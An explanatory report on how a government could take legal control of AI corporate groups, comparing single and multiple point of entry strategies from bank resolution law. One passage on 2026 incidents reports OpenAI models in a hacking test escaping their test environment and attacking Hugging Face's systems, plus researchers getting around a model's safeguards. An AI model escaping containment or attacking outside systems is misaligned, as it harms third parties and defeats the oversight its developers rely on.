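# Single and Multiple Points of Entry for Taking Legal Control of AI Corporate Groups

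## What is a point of entry, and why does it matter for AI companies?

A point of entry is the company in a corporate group that a public authority uses legal powers to take over. The term comes from bank regulation, where resolution is the legal process in which an authority takes charge of a failing firm and keeps its essential functions running. The largest banking groups contain thousands of separate companies, and after the financial crisis of 2007–08 regulators had to work out which of them to take over when a group failed. They arrived at two strategies. In a single point of entry (SPE) resolution, an authority takes over one company, normally the holding company at the top, while its subsidiaries keep operating. In a multiple point of entry (MPE) resolution, authorities take over two or more companies in the group separately.

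The most capable AI models also come from companies that belong to corporate groups. A nonprofit controls the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Other developers take money from the cloud companies that rent them computers. A government that wanted legal control of one of these developers' models would have to choose which company to enter and determine whether entering that one was enough.

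### One group, many legal persons

Each company in a corporate group is a separate legal person, even though people usually speak of the group as one thing. Each owns its own property, signs its own contracts, has its own directors and owes its own debts. Even a parent that holds every share in a subsidiary does not own the subsidiary's software or buildings, and as a rule it does not owe the subsidiary's debts. An authority that takes over one company therefore gets what that company has, including any rights that company holds over others.

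An AI group might consist of three companies, TopCo, LabCo and SalesCo. TopCo is a holding company, meaning that its main assets are shares in other companies. It wholly owns its two subsidiaries, LabCo and SalesCo. LabCo employs the researchers, rents the computers and holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. SalesCo signs up customers and runs the app through which they use the model. LabCo and SalesCo are operating companies, meaning that they employ people, make contracts and run the business. All three companies are affiliates of one another because TopCo controls the other two. LabCo and SalesCo own no shares in each other, and their only direct link is a licence that lets SalesCo offer LabCo's model.

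Suppose an authority enters at TopCo. It can then use TopCo's votes in both subsidiaries to replace their directors, which gives it indirect control of the whole group. LabCo still owns the weights, so an order to delete or move them has to go through LabCo's new board and then the engineers who hold the passwords.

If the authority enters at LabCo instead, it controls the weights and the staff directly, but it gains only LabCo's rights under the licence over SalesCo. It may be able to cut off the supply of the model, if the contract allows, but it cannot run the customer accounts. Entry at SalesCo gives it even less control, since it could close the app while LabCo went on training the next model.

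An authority's reach is the set of assets and decisions it can command after entering at a given company. Shares extend that reach only downwards, to the company's subsidiaries. To reach a parent or sister company, the authority depends on contracts. Some assets are outside the group. For example, LabCo rents its computers from an outside cloud company, so none of the three points of entry gives the authority control of them. The authority may also depend on shared services, which are staff, systems, data or contracts that one group company holds and others use. If LabCo's engineers maintain SalesCo's app, an authority that enters only SalesCo will need LabCo's help to keep the app running.

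Money and Banking's *E Pluribus Unum*, an explainer by economists, uses a similar example of a three-company bank, with the holding company and one subsidiary in the group's home country and the second subsidiary abroad. The border matters in banking because each country's authority has powers only over companies within its jurisdiction. The border is also part of the standard definitions, which come from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Under the FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), a single national authority applies its powers at the top of the group in SPE. In MPE, two or more authorities apply theirs to different parts, and the group will probably break up, perhaps by country, region or line of business. Multiple points of entry don't require a border, though,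 because one government that took over LabCo and SalesCo in separate proceedings would also be using two.

The two strategies can be combined. The FSB describes mixtures, such as a global group that divides into regional blocs, each with a single point of entry. It also counts a parent that runs a business itself as a "holding company", and warns that such a parent may be harder to take over. That would be the case in the example if TopCo, rather than LabCo, employed the researchers. Under the guidance, the choice of strategy depends on how closely the parts of the group rely on one another. SPE suits a tightly integrated firm, while MPE suits one whose subsidiaries are separately funded and could survive alone. Some groups would have to reorganise in advance for either strategy to work.

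### Control rights and economic rights

Owning a company often does not mean controlling it, although so far TopCo has both owned and controlled everything beneath it. An ordinary share carries both economic rights, which are claims on a company's profits and on what remains if it is wound up, and control rights, which are powers to appoint directors, vote or give binding instructions. A company's charter can allocate these rights in different proportions.

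Suppose TopCo has 1,000 shares, all with the same claim on profits. Outside investors hold 900 Class A shares with one vote each, and the founder holds 100 Class B shares with ten votes each. The founder then has 10 per cent of the economic rights but 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53 per cent. If shareholders vote on each board seat separately, the founder can choose the whole board. Some charters allow cumulative voting, in which a shareholder can cast all its votes for one candidate, and the investors could then win some seats. A charter can go further and create one special share that pays no dividend and carries the sole right to appoint directors.

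A government that seized all 900 Class A shares would collect 90 per cent of TopCo's profits but could not appoint any directors, whereas the 100 Class B shares would give it control of the company. The government must therefore acquire the right kind of interest as well as identify the right company.

Bank resolution mostly hides the difference between control and a claim on profits. When authorities "bail in" a bank, they wipe out the old shares and turn debts into new ones, so the votes and the profits move together to new owners. In an AI group, votes and profits can go to different holders, a distinction the American debate over public shareholdings has tended to overlook. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that in June 2026 President Trump hinted favourably at government stakes in the top AI companies, while David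 Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation. By November the US government held equity in 40 companies across the economy. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, calls these holdings bids for control, unlike the rescues of the past. Whether a stake gives control depends on the votes, vetoes and board seats that come with it, so even a large holding without them is only an investment.

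### Entering a company that is not failing

Authorities take control of a bank because it is failing and someone has to bear its losses. Under the US law passed after the financial crisis, large financial firms must write "living wills", which are plans for how they could fail without harming financial stability, and a federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), can wind down a failing holding company (Zhang, 2025). Much of this system is meant to make shareholders and bondholders bear the losses instead of taxpayers.

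A government could decide to enter an AI developer that is solvent, even flourishing, because its model is dangerous or strategically important. The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists four events, none of them a financial failure, that could push Washington towards operational control of AI developers or beyond it: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

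Some proposals keep a bank-like trigger. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) would have the government step in only if the two companies collapsed financially. The government would then split each company into a research organisation resembling a national laboratory and a computing operation resembling a public utility. In bank terms, this split by business line looks more like the result of MPE than of SPE, although the essay does not discuss which legal entities hold which parts. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) instead wants the state to seize AI companies because he considers them holders of a weapon of mass destruction. The state would pay their owners nothing and would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national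 defence.

If the authority takes over a solvent company, shareholders still have something to lose, so compensation becomes a large issue, and bonds designed to absorb a bank's losses serve no purpose. The trigger also affects where the authority enters. In a failing bank, it looks for the company that can absorb losses, whereas in a dangerous lab it looks for the company from which someone can stop, move or hand over a model. Whatever the reason for acting, and whether or not a takeover is wise, the authority has to enter at some company. Which company to enter is a narrower question than whether to nationalise, and the debate has given it much less attention.

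### The question in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made state control of AI developers a practical subject. In June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. An order addressed to the developer was enough to cut off access, without any official entering the company or replacing a director.

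Then in July, OpenAI models in an internal test of their hacking ability broke out of the testing environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Within days, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The article also describes the June episode. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists details OpenAI still had not disclosed. By then, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced serious containment failures of their own. At an event that week, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for "well-defined government response capabilities,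 in place before the next major incident".

A takeover becomes relevant when a company refuses a government order, or when officials no longer trust the people who would carry it out. People disagree about how likely that is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by Futurism in March that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies and expects state control to begin with equity stakes, subsidies, government purchasing and export controls. The Cairo Review likewise treats seizure as the most extreme of a range of measures, and argues that the real contest is over custody of the models and the authority to release them. Some also oppose government control on principle, for instance the R Street Institute in *The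 United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Even writers who take government seizure of an AI lab seriously tend to skip over how it would work legally. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, leaves the mechanisms aside, assuming that a sufficiently motivated government can change the rules. That may well be right, but legislators would still have to specify which companies a new statute covered, and officials enforcing it would still find the weights in one company and the customer contracts in another.

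No jurisdiction has a resolution regime for AI developers, meaning a legal process for taking over a developer and keeping its essential functions running. Existing rules govern developers' conduct. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), three US states had enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks by August, while the federal government was regularly blocking model releases on unspecified criteria. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. China has strong informal means of steering its AI companies, but these are not a legal procedure for taking control of one.

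In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) looked for AI counterparts to six parts of post-crisis bank regulation and found only partial counterparts to living wills (bank resolution plans). Anthropic's 2023 safety policy contained commitments to pause or halt work, but a 2026 rewrite replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports. Mehta concludes that AI needs a formal equivalent of the bank resolution plan, but acknowledges that the comparison is limited because AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, and because nobody can act as a central bank once a misaligned system has spread.

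An AI developer that runs out of money goes into ordinary bankruptcy by default. In October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a nonbinding resolution calling for this to remain the case, with no public rescue (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Bankruptcy also works company by company. The court deals with the debtor's "estate", which US law defines as virtually all of the debtor's own legal and equitable interests. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) warns that the estate will be hard to define for AI businesses, because their own code and data are bound up with licensed components and other firms' infrastructure. If only TopCo in the three-company group filed for bankruptcy, its estate would include its shares in LabCo, but the weights would still belong to LabCo. Bankruptcy would be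 of little use against a solvent developer, since US law lets creditors force a company into it mainly when the company has stopped paying its debts.

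## How does single-point-of-entry resolution work in a bank?

Ordinary bankruptcy is also the default for a large American bank holding company. Title II of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC take over the company instead when a bankruptcy would seriously harm the financial system. Before 2010, the FDIC could take over only insured banks, not their parent companies or sister companies outside banking.

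Title II leaves open which companies in a group the FDIC should take control of, and the agency chose the holding company alone. It set out its plans in a Federal Register notice for public comment, *Resolution of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), and in more detail in its *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024). It chose this approach mainly because a big bank's lines of business seldom match its legal entities. One company may make the trades while another funds them and a third runs the computers, so closing any of them could stop the rest. If the FDIC takes control of only the parent, the subsidiaries can all stay open.

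### From the decision to the new owners

The FDIC can act only if three parties agree, in a process known as the "three keys". Two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and two-thirds of the FDIC's own board must vote to recommend a takeover. To approve it, the Treasury Secretary must then consult the President and find, among other things, that the company is in default or in danger of it, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously damage US financial stability, and that no private rescue is available.

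If the company's directors do not consent, the Treasury Secretary petitions a federal court in Washington, which has 24 hours to review the decision. The court can consider only whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily in finding that the company is failing and that it is a financial company. Unless the court rules against the Secretary within that time, the FDIC becomes the receiver. Because both findings are required, the government could not use Title II against a healthy bank, or against an AI developer in any condition.

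The FDIC would prefer to start late on a Friday, after US markets close, so that it has the weekend to work. As receiver, it replaces the holding company's shareholders, directors and officers, and the old board ceases to exist. The subsidiaries' owner changes, but they do not enter any legal proceeding, and they keep their licences, contracts, staff and customers.

The new owner is a bridge company, a temporary company that the FDIC sets up to receive the failed firm's assets. The FDIC moves nearly everything the holding company owned into the bridge, chiefly its shares in the subsidiaries and the loans it had made to them. The FDIC needs no approval from a court, a regulator or the customers. The holding company's shareholders and most of its unsecured creditors stay behind, with claims against the receivership. Debts backed by collateral move with the collateral, and the FDIC can also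 transfer what the company owes to essential suppliers. Because the bridge has the old company's assets and few of its debts, the FDIC expects private lenders to be willing to fund it.

The FDIC fills the bridge's board and top posts from a list of people it has already vetted. It keeps the power to dismiss directors and to approve restructuring plans and large uses of capital, but the new managers run the group day to day. By law it cannot keep executives who were responsible for the failure, but it expects to retain the vast majority of other staff.

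The steps so far have not helped the subsidiaries, where the losses are. To restore their capital, the FDIC would first have the bridge company forgive loans that the holding company had made to them. Each forgiven loan reduces what a subsidiary owes and so raises its equity by the same amount. To provide cash, the FDIC can borrow from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, up to 10 per cent of the group's total assets at first and later up to 90 per cent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The FDIC can only lend this money and may not use it to cover a shortfall in a company's capital. If the group cannot repay, the FDIC must recover the money through a levy on other large financial companies.

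Meanwhile, the old holding company's creditors file their claims, probably within a 90-day window set by the FDIC, and independent experts value the bridge. The FDIC then pays the claims largely in new shares and bonds. Creditors come before shareholders, so the old shareholders get nothing unless every creditor is repaid in full. Once the former bondholders own the new shares, the bridge becomes an ordinary private company, probably smaller than the original because the FDIC expects to sell or close parts of the group. In 2013 the FDIC expected the process to take six to nine months, but by 2024 it expected at least nine. The law allows a bridge to exist for two years, with up to three one-year extensions.

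Some other countries plan to bail in the existing company at or near failure instead of using a bridge company, but the same people bear the losses.

### A worked example

Suppose a holding company has one subsidiary, a bank. The bank has assets of 100. It owes 80 to outsiders such as depositors and 8 to the holding company, which leaves it with equity of 12. The holding company owns the bank's shares, worth 12, and the loan of 8. It raised that 20 by selling its own shares for 12 and bonds for 8. The table shows the bank's balance sheet after a loss of 15 and after a loss of 25.

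| The bank | Before | Loss of 15 | Loan then forgiven | Loss of 25 | Loan then forgiven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 85 | 75 | 75 |
| Owed to outsiders | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Owed to the holding company | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Equity | 12 | −3 | 5 | −13 | −5 |

After a loss of 15, the bank has assets of 85 and debts of 88, so it is insolvent by 3. The FDIC takes control of the holding company, moves the shares and the loan to a bridge company, and has the bridge company forgive the loan. The bank now owes only the 80 to outsiders and has equity of 5. It stays open throughout, and its depositors lose nothing.

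The old holding company's investors now have claims on a bridge worth 5, since its only asset is a bank worth 5. The bondholders rank ahead of the shareholders and are owed 8, so they receive all the shares in the new company and lose 3. The shareholders lose their entire 12. Together, the two groups have absorbed the loss of 15.

A loss of 25 is more than this structure can absorb. Forgiving the loan reduces the bank's debts to 80, but its assets are only 75. The shareholders and bondholders have lost all of their 20, and the holding company has nothing left to contribute. An authority now has to take control of the bank itself. In the Federal Register notice, the FDIC warned that the subsidiaries with the greatest losses would go into their own receiverships, and that their creditors, possibly including depositors with balances above the insurance limit, would bear the remaining loss. The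 group would then have two points of entry, and if the subsidiary were a securities broker or a foreign company, a different law would govern the second proceeding.

In theory, then, entry at the top works for losses of up to 20, but the practical limit is lower because a bank with no equity could not open on Monday morning. The FDIC intends to restore enough capital to each important subsidiary to satisfy its regulators and reassure the market. If that required capital equal to 5 per cent of assets, for example, the strategy would stop working at a loss of just under 16.

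The FDIC's 2013 example is an invented company, ABC Universal Holdings, with losses of between $140 billion and $155 billion. On the higher figure, the shareholders lose all of their $128 billion, and the holders of subordinated bonds, which rank just above shares, lose all of their $15 billion. Ordinary bondholders have claims of $120 billion and lose $12 billion. For the rest, they receive $100 billion in shares of the new company and $8 billion in its bonds. They also receive warrants or similar rights, which would let them buy more shares at a set price. If the experts have valued the company too low, these rights let the creditors recover some of the difference later.

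### What has to be in place beforehand

In the example, the right amount of debt happens to be in the right companies. Real banks have to arrange this in advance, and the FSB's 2013 guidance sets out the preconditions.

The holding company needs enough equity and loss-absorbing debt, meaning bonds that an authority can write down or turn into shares when a bank fails. The bankruptcy lawyer Thomas Moers Mayer, in *Dangerous Defects in Resolution Planning for Global Systemically Important Banks*, puts the minimum for the largest banks at 18 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, with roughly a third of that in long-term debt. Risk-weighting counts riskier assets for more, so a property construction loan counts at double its book value and a US Treasury bond at zero.

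Who owns the bonds also matters, because a write-down could cause financial trouble for other banks, insurers and pension funds that hold a lot of them. The bonds should also rank below deposits. An authority must normally treat creditors of the same rank alike, so if bonds and deposits ranked equally, it would struggle to impose losses on bondholders while sparing depositors.

American rules deal with the ranking problem by having the holding company issue the bonds instead of the bank. The holding company has no depositors, and its bondholders can draw on a subsidiary's assets only after the subsidiary has paid its own creditors. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 also requires the holding company to be "clean", which means it may not issue short-term debt to outsiders and faces restrictions on the derivatives it can enter into and the guarantees it can give for its subsidiaries.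 This limits the losses in a takeover to a small group, mostly people who bought long-term bonds knowing the risk.

The group also needs a way to pass losses up to the holding company and capital down to the subsidiary. It usually does this through a loan from the parent to the subsidiary, like the 8 in the example, but the loan must rank below the subsidiary's debts to outsiders. Suppose it ranked equally with them and the bank went into liquidation after the loss of 15. The bank would have 85 to pay claims of 88. The holding company would get back about 7.7 of its 8, and the outsiders would lose about 2.7, although the loan should have protected them. The FSB also warns about set-off, the right to cancel one debt against another. If the bank had lent 3 back to its parent and could set this off, the parent would have only 5 left to forgive.

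Deciding in advance where to put these loans is difficult. Money that the parent has already lent to its London subsidiary doesn't help if the losses occur in New York. The parent can send money it has kept to any subsidiary, but London's regulators then have less reason to believe that the London subsidiary will receive it. According to the FDIC, the largest US banks lend some of the money in advance and keep some at the parent.

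The subsidiaries must then be able to keep running while their parent is in receivership. Many derivatives contracts let one side cancel if the other side's parent fails, and a mass cancellation could force the bank to sell assets quickly at low prices. Title II suspends that right for one business day, which gives the FDIC time to move the parent's guarantees to the bridge. Regulators have since made the largest banks write similar terms into their contracts. These terms also apply in bankruptcy and are more likely to be enforced abroad.

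The big US banks have also put the services their companies provide to one another on commercial terms, and have rewritten important supply contracts so that they continue through a resolution. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve have recommended that companies providing critical services inside a group hold enough resources to run for six months without help from the parent. Banks also identify essential employees and plan how to keep them. Even so, a change of owner can require new regulatory approvals, including for the new directors.

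None of these preparations depends on losses or debt, so they are relevant to a takeover of any group. In the AI group described earlier, a takeover of TopCo could cause LabCo to lose access to its computers if the cloud contract allowed the supplier to end the service when control changed.

Finally, foreign authorities have to hold back. A regulator that doubts whether the parent will support the local subsidiary can ring-fence it, which means keeping its assets in the country or starting a separate local proceeding. If several regulators do so, the resolution has many points of entry instead of one. The FSB therefore wants the home authority to assure the others that capital and cash will reach their subsidiaries, and wants each bank's regulators to agree in writing on when the foreign ones will stand aside. These promises are made before a crisis, and the FDIC acknowledged in 2013 that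 foreign authorities might ring-fence during one to protect their own interests.

### Has it ever happened?

No authority has yet used a single point of entry to resolve a bank on the FSB's annual list of global systemically important banks. When the FDIC published its 2024 report, its chairman at the time, Martin Gruenberg, said there would be "questions as to whether it can be done" until the agency had done it successfully (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). In *Too Scared to Use*, the law professor Jeffery Zhang (2026) still describes the procedure as untested.

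Single-point-of-entry resolution has come closest to being tested in March 2023, when Credit Suisse failed. An FDIC official later described this as the first collapse of a global bank since the financial crisis. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready, with the parent company as the point of entry, but instead arranged a state-supported takeover by UBS, a larger Swiss bank.

The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, gave the reason that month. She said that using the plan was legally possible but that in practice "the economic damage would be considerable". Markets were already in a panic after the run on Silicon Valley Bank in California, but she was speaking about globally active banks in general, which she said "cannot simply be wound up" according to such a plan. Her objection is more damaging to the strategy than one limited to that week's panic would be, because the plans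 exist for exactly those banks.

Switzerland had experienced regulators, the legal power to act and a finished resolution plan, but it chose a bailout for Credit Suisse instead. Nobody tried the plan, so the case does not show that it would have failed.

### Doubts about the American plans

Zhang thinks American officials would make the same choice. He argues that in a panic they face pressure to rescue everyone, and a mistake could destroy millions of jobs, so they turn to methods that have worked before. They are therefore very unlikely to try a new tool, and people lose confidence in it the longer it goes unused. He also objects that Title II deals with one company at a time, an objection that would apply even if officials were willing to use it. That approach may be enough when only one company is in trouble, but when depositors doubt every bank at once, they need a guarantee that covers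 the whole system, as deposit insurance does.

Zhang proposes that Congress extend the procedure to somewhat smaller institutions, so that officials can practise on failures that would not threaten the whole economy. However, large regional banking groups have simple structures, with almost everything inside the bank, and the FDIC had already argued that it is usually better to take over the bank and leave the holding company to bankruptcy. Practice cases suited to a single point of entry could therefore be rare.

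The FDIC also maintains that officials could complete the three-key approval quickly, pointing out that they used a similar voting process at short notice in March 2023. However, they used it then to approve emergency measures for failing banks, including protection for uninsured depositors. The episode supports the FDIC's claim about speed, but it also fits Zhang's prediction about what officials choose under pressure.

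Mayer has a different worry, that the holding company's money might never reach the bank. In the example, suppose the holding company had put its 8 into Treasury bonds instead of lending it to the bank, and the bank had borrowed the missing 8 from outsiders. After a loss of 15, the bank would owe outsiders 88 and have assets of 85. Wiping out the holding company's bondholders would not help the bank, because the bank never owed them anything. The bank would survive only if the holding company gave it the Treasury bonds.

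The eight US global banks use contracts called secured support agreements, in which the holding company commits to supporting its main subsidiaries. Mayer considers these contracts defective. From the banks' disclosures, he believes that the parties can amend them without regulators' prior consent and change the assets that back them, and that the commitments may not be enforceable once the holding company is bankrupt. Managers could then send money to a trading business while the insured bank failed. He thinks regulators reviewing the banks' plans could fix this without new legislation by insisting on disclosure and a right to enforce the agreements.

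He also sees a contradiction in the strategy. It treats the bank and its parent as separate companies, so that one can fail while the other stays open, but it also treats them as a single company by assuming that the parent's capital will cover the bank's losses. He does not believe that any holding company could supply cash fast enough to save an insolvent bank. He would rather have regulators try to make bailouts cheaper than try to avoid them altogether, a goal he considers unattainable.

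Mayer acknowledges that three law professors who commented on drafts of his paper still disagree with him. Some practising lawyers do too. His criticism is stronger for bankruptcy than for Title II, although he also finds fault with the FDIC's powers. In a bankruptcy, the holding company's managers normally stay in charge and have to keep their promises. Under Title II, the FDIC appoints the bridge's board, controls large uses of capital and can borrow from the Treasury, so it has the authority and, up to a limit, the cash to support the bank. But bankruptcy is the first option under the law, and all eight banks base their living wills on a single point of entry in bankruptcy. BNY Mellon and Wells Fargo switched to it only after regulators rejected their plans for multiple points of entry.

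Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks, sits on the FDIC's board, and used to draft living wills for banks. In a speech in January, he pointed out that neither Credit Suisse nor Silicon Valley Bank followed its plan when it failed (Gould 2026). He sees the plans as the result of a long compliance exercise and thinks nobody handling a failing bank would find them easy to use. In the early years, individual firms spent between $500,000 and $105 million a year on them, according to a government audit cited by Zhang.

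Gould also objects to how regulators have run the process. In 2016 they found that the plans of five of the eight global banks fell short of the legal standard, and he says they applied expectations they had never published. They then issued guidance, which is not supposed to be binding, but the banks treated it as binding because a bank that repeatedly fails the review can face restrictions or even a break-up. The guidance led them to build financial models that Gould, who was once hired to check some of them, thinks rely heavily on assumptions.

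He would nevertheless keep the plans for holding companies, partly because Congress requires them and partly because a company's managers have a proper role in its bankruptcy. He wants regulators to use their discretion over how often banks must file and what the plans must contain. He is much more critical of the separate plans that the FDIC requires from insured banks, and he finds no clear legal basis for them.

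The best defence of living wills is that they are useful even if nobody follows them. The FDIC credits the process with reducing the number of legal entities in the big groups, simplifying their ownership, and giving regulators information they could not get elsewhere about links between companies. Even Mayer calls this kind of simplification "unquestionably beneficial". Gould agrees that the plans have changed how banks organise themselves, but he objects to this because he does not think regulators should use guidance to dictate a company's structure.

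## How does entity-by-entity resolution work, and what happened when groups were split?

The global banks HSBC, in Britain, and Santander and BBVA, in Spain, plan for multiple points of entry, so that authorities could take over their parts separately. Their foreign subsidiaries mostly raise money locally, so a national authority could run or sell one without first taking over the head office. *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks* (Bolton and Oehmke, 2019) gives HSBC and Santander as examples of decentralised banks that suit this strategy, and quotes HSBC's 2015 annual report, which called a break-up at the level of its subsidiary banks "the optimal approach". HSBC has since divided itself into three groups for this purpose, in Europe, Asia and the United States, each with its own point of entry.

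### How a planned split works

Suppose a group has two banks like the one in the earlier example, one in Europe and one in Asia. Each has assets of 100, owes 80 to depositors and other outsiders, and has equity of 12 held by the parent. In an SPE group, each bank borrows the remaining 8 from the parent. In an MPE group, each bank sells bonds worth 8 directly to outside investors.

If the Asian bank loses 15, it is insolvent by 3, as before. The Asian authority takes control of it, cancels the parent's shares and turns the bonds into new shares. The bank now owes only 80 and has equity of 5, which belongs to the former bondholders. The parent has lost its investment of 12 and no longer controls the Asian bank. The European bank never enters resolution, and its bondholders lose nothing.

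The Asian authority could also have sold the bank, moved its business to a bridge company or wound it down. If the European bank also failed, the European authority could choose a different method.

The main drawback of MPE appears if the Asian bank loses 25. It would then have assets of 75 against debts of 80, even after its bondholders had lost everything, and the Asian authority would have no claim on the European bank's money. In an SPE group, the parent could collect its loan of 8 from the European bank and pass the money to the Asian bank, leaving it with equity of 3. But European regulators would have to let the money go, whereas an MPE group doesn't depend on their consent.

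### What each part needs

Most of the FSB's preconditions for MPE concern how well each part of the group could manage alone. Each company that an authority might enter needs enough loss-absorbing debt to cover its own losses and those of the subsidiaries below it, unless the authority could wind that company down without harming the rest of the group. It also needs its own sources of funding. Group companies can still lend to one another, but on the terms an outside lender would offer and within limits, so that one failure does not cause another. Guarantees between them should be limited for the same reason.

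Services are harder to separate than money. The FSB tells authorities to ask whether a local business depends on other group companies for staff, computer systems or infrastructure. If it does, a break-up could stop it from working even when it has plenty of capital. One solution is to put the shared services in a separate company that only provides them and has enough capital to survive its customers' failure. The other two that Money and Banking lists are keeping the services inside each business and buying them from an outside supplier. The AI group in the first section would fail the FSB's test because LabCo's engineers maintain SalesCo's app.

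Service contracts must also remain enforceable in every country where they apply after the group splits. Each part needs continued access to payment and settlement systems, and should record its own trades and manage its own risks. It must be able to produce its own accounts and separate its information systems from those of the rest of the group. Otherwise the official who takes charge may not know what the company owns.

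The FSB wants the authorities to prepare too, by agreeing which assets each proceeding covers and when each authority will act, because the first to act could start a scramble for assets. Their plans also have to be consistent with one another, so three authorities can't all count on selling their part of the group to the same buyer.

All this is expensive. Money and Banking points out that large banks save money by sharing trading systems, customer data and legal staff, and that they may lose some of those savings if they set these up to survive a break-up.

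### Lehman Brothers, 2008

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, also came under the control of many separate officials, but nobody had prepared it for that. Its parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings, filed for bankruptcy in New York on 15 September 2008, and its subsidiaries entered their own proceedings over the following days and months.

Sources disagree about how many companies Lehman had. A 2010 report by a group of bank supervisors, published by the BIS (Bank for International Settlements), counts 2,985 legal entities in about 50 countries. IFR's *How Lehman was carved up, and hedge funds won big* gives more than 7,000 in 40 countries. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, counts 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. These sources are probably counting different things. Morgan Lewis and IFR both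 report at least 75 separate insolvency proceedings.

Lehman's business did not follow its legal structure. According to the BIS report, a trade made in one company could be recorded on the books of another, and the parent managed cash for the whole group. These arrangements worked as long as one management ran everything. No single American agency had the power to resolve all the important companies, and after the bankruptcy filing each one answered to its own court or official.

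#### Cash

The London company, Lehman's main European broker, ran out of cash at once. It was taken over by administrators, the insolvency specialists who replace a failed company's directors under English law. One of them, Tony Lomas, said in a speech that New York had withheld $3 billion from London on the Sunday before the filing, and that he spent his first 48 hours trying to raise $100 million, partly to pay staff (Williams, 2011, *Untangling the mess*). The administrators later filed in a New York court to demand $8 billion back from the American side, according to City A.M.'s *ADMINISTRATORS*.

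The American broker, by contrast, stayed out of bankruptcy at first, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it enough to keep operating until Barclays, a British bank, bought much of its business. The BIS report uses this contrast to show that an orderly wind-down needs a source of cash. Both companies belonged to the same failing group, so the parent's weakness alone can't explain why the London company collapsed faster.

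#### Staff and data

The sale to Barclays kept the American brokerage business going, but it took people and systems from the companies left behind. *The State of the Estate* (2009), a presentation to the bankruptcy court by the parent company, Lehman Brothers Holdings, reports that on the day of the filing the parent had lost all accounting systems and had no inventory of assets. The parent had 170 staff, while the other businesses had almost 25,000. A week later, many of the people who understood the parent's assets worked for Barclays. In January 2009 the parent still depended on Barclays' systems to manage assets, settle trades and report to the court on time.

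Bryan Marsal, who managed the parent's bankruptcy, later said of the result, "We didn't know for 90 days who we owed money to". Money and Banking quotes the interview from a book by the economist Larry Ball.

The administrators of Lehman's London company had similar trouble. In *LBIE Final Report October 2025*, their last report to creditors, Grant, Kelly and colleagues (2025) say they took over more than 5,500 staff, along with positions with about 6,000 trading partners. They had to work out which of the company's more than 2,000 computer applications it needed, and they settled on 120. A bank with a finished MPE plan would have done that work before it failed.

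#### Claims between the companies

Because the companies had traded with and lent to one another, each became a creditor of the others. Other Lehman companies filed claims of more than £35 billion against the London company in 2012. The London company's settlement with the American broker took effect only in June 2013. Until then, much of the property that the broker held for the London company's clients could not go back to them.

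The officials in charge had reasons not to cooperate. Each owed duties to the creditors of one company, and sharing information or conceding a claim could leave those creditors worse off. In May 2009, representatives of Lehman companies in the United States, Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a non-binding cooperation protocol. London's administrators did not sign, and InvestmentNews' *Lehman bankruptcy hits stumbling block* reported a dispute between British and American lawyers over whether the companies should cooperate at all.

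How much creditors recovered depended on which Lehman company owed them money. The London company paid its ordinary creditors in full, with interest, but the first payment came more than four years after the collapse, and the administration ended only in October 2025. Creditors of three Lehman derivatives companies also recovered everything. By contrast, the first estimate for creditors in the American bankruptcy was about 21 per cent of their claims. Fleming and Sarkar found in 2014 that the parent's ordinary bondholders and other senior unsecured creditors had so far recovered less than similar creditors in comparable failures.

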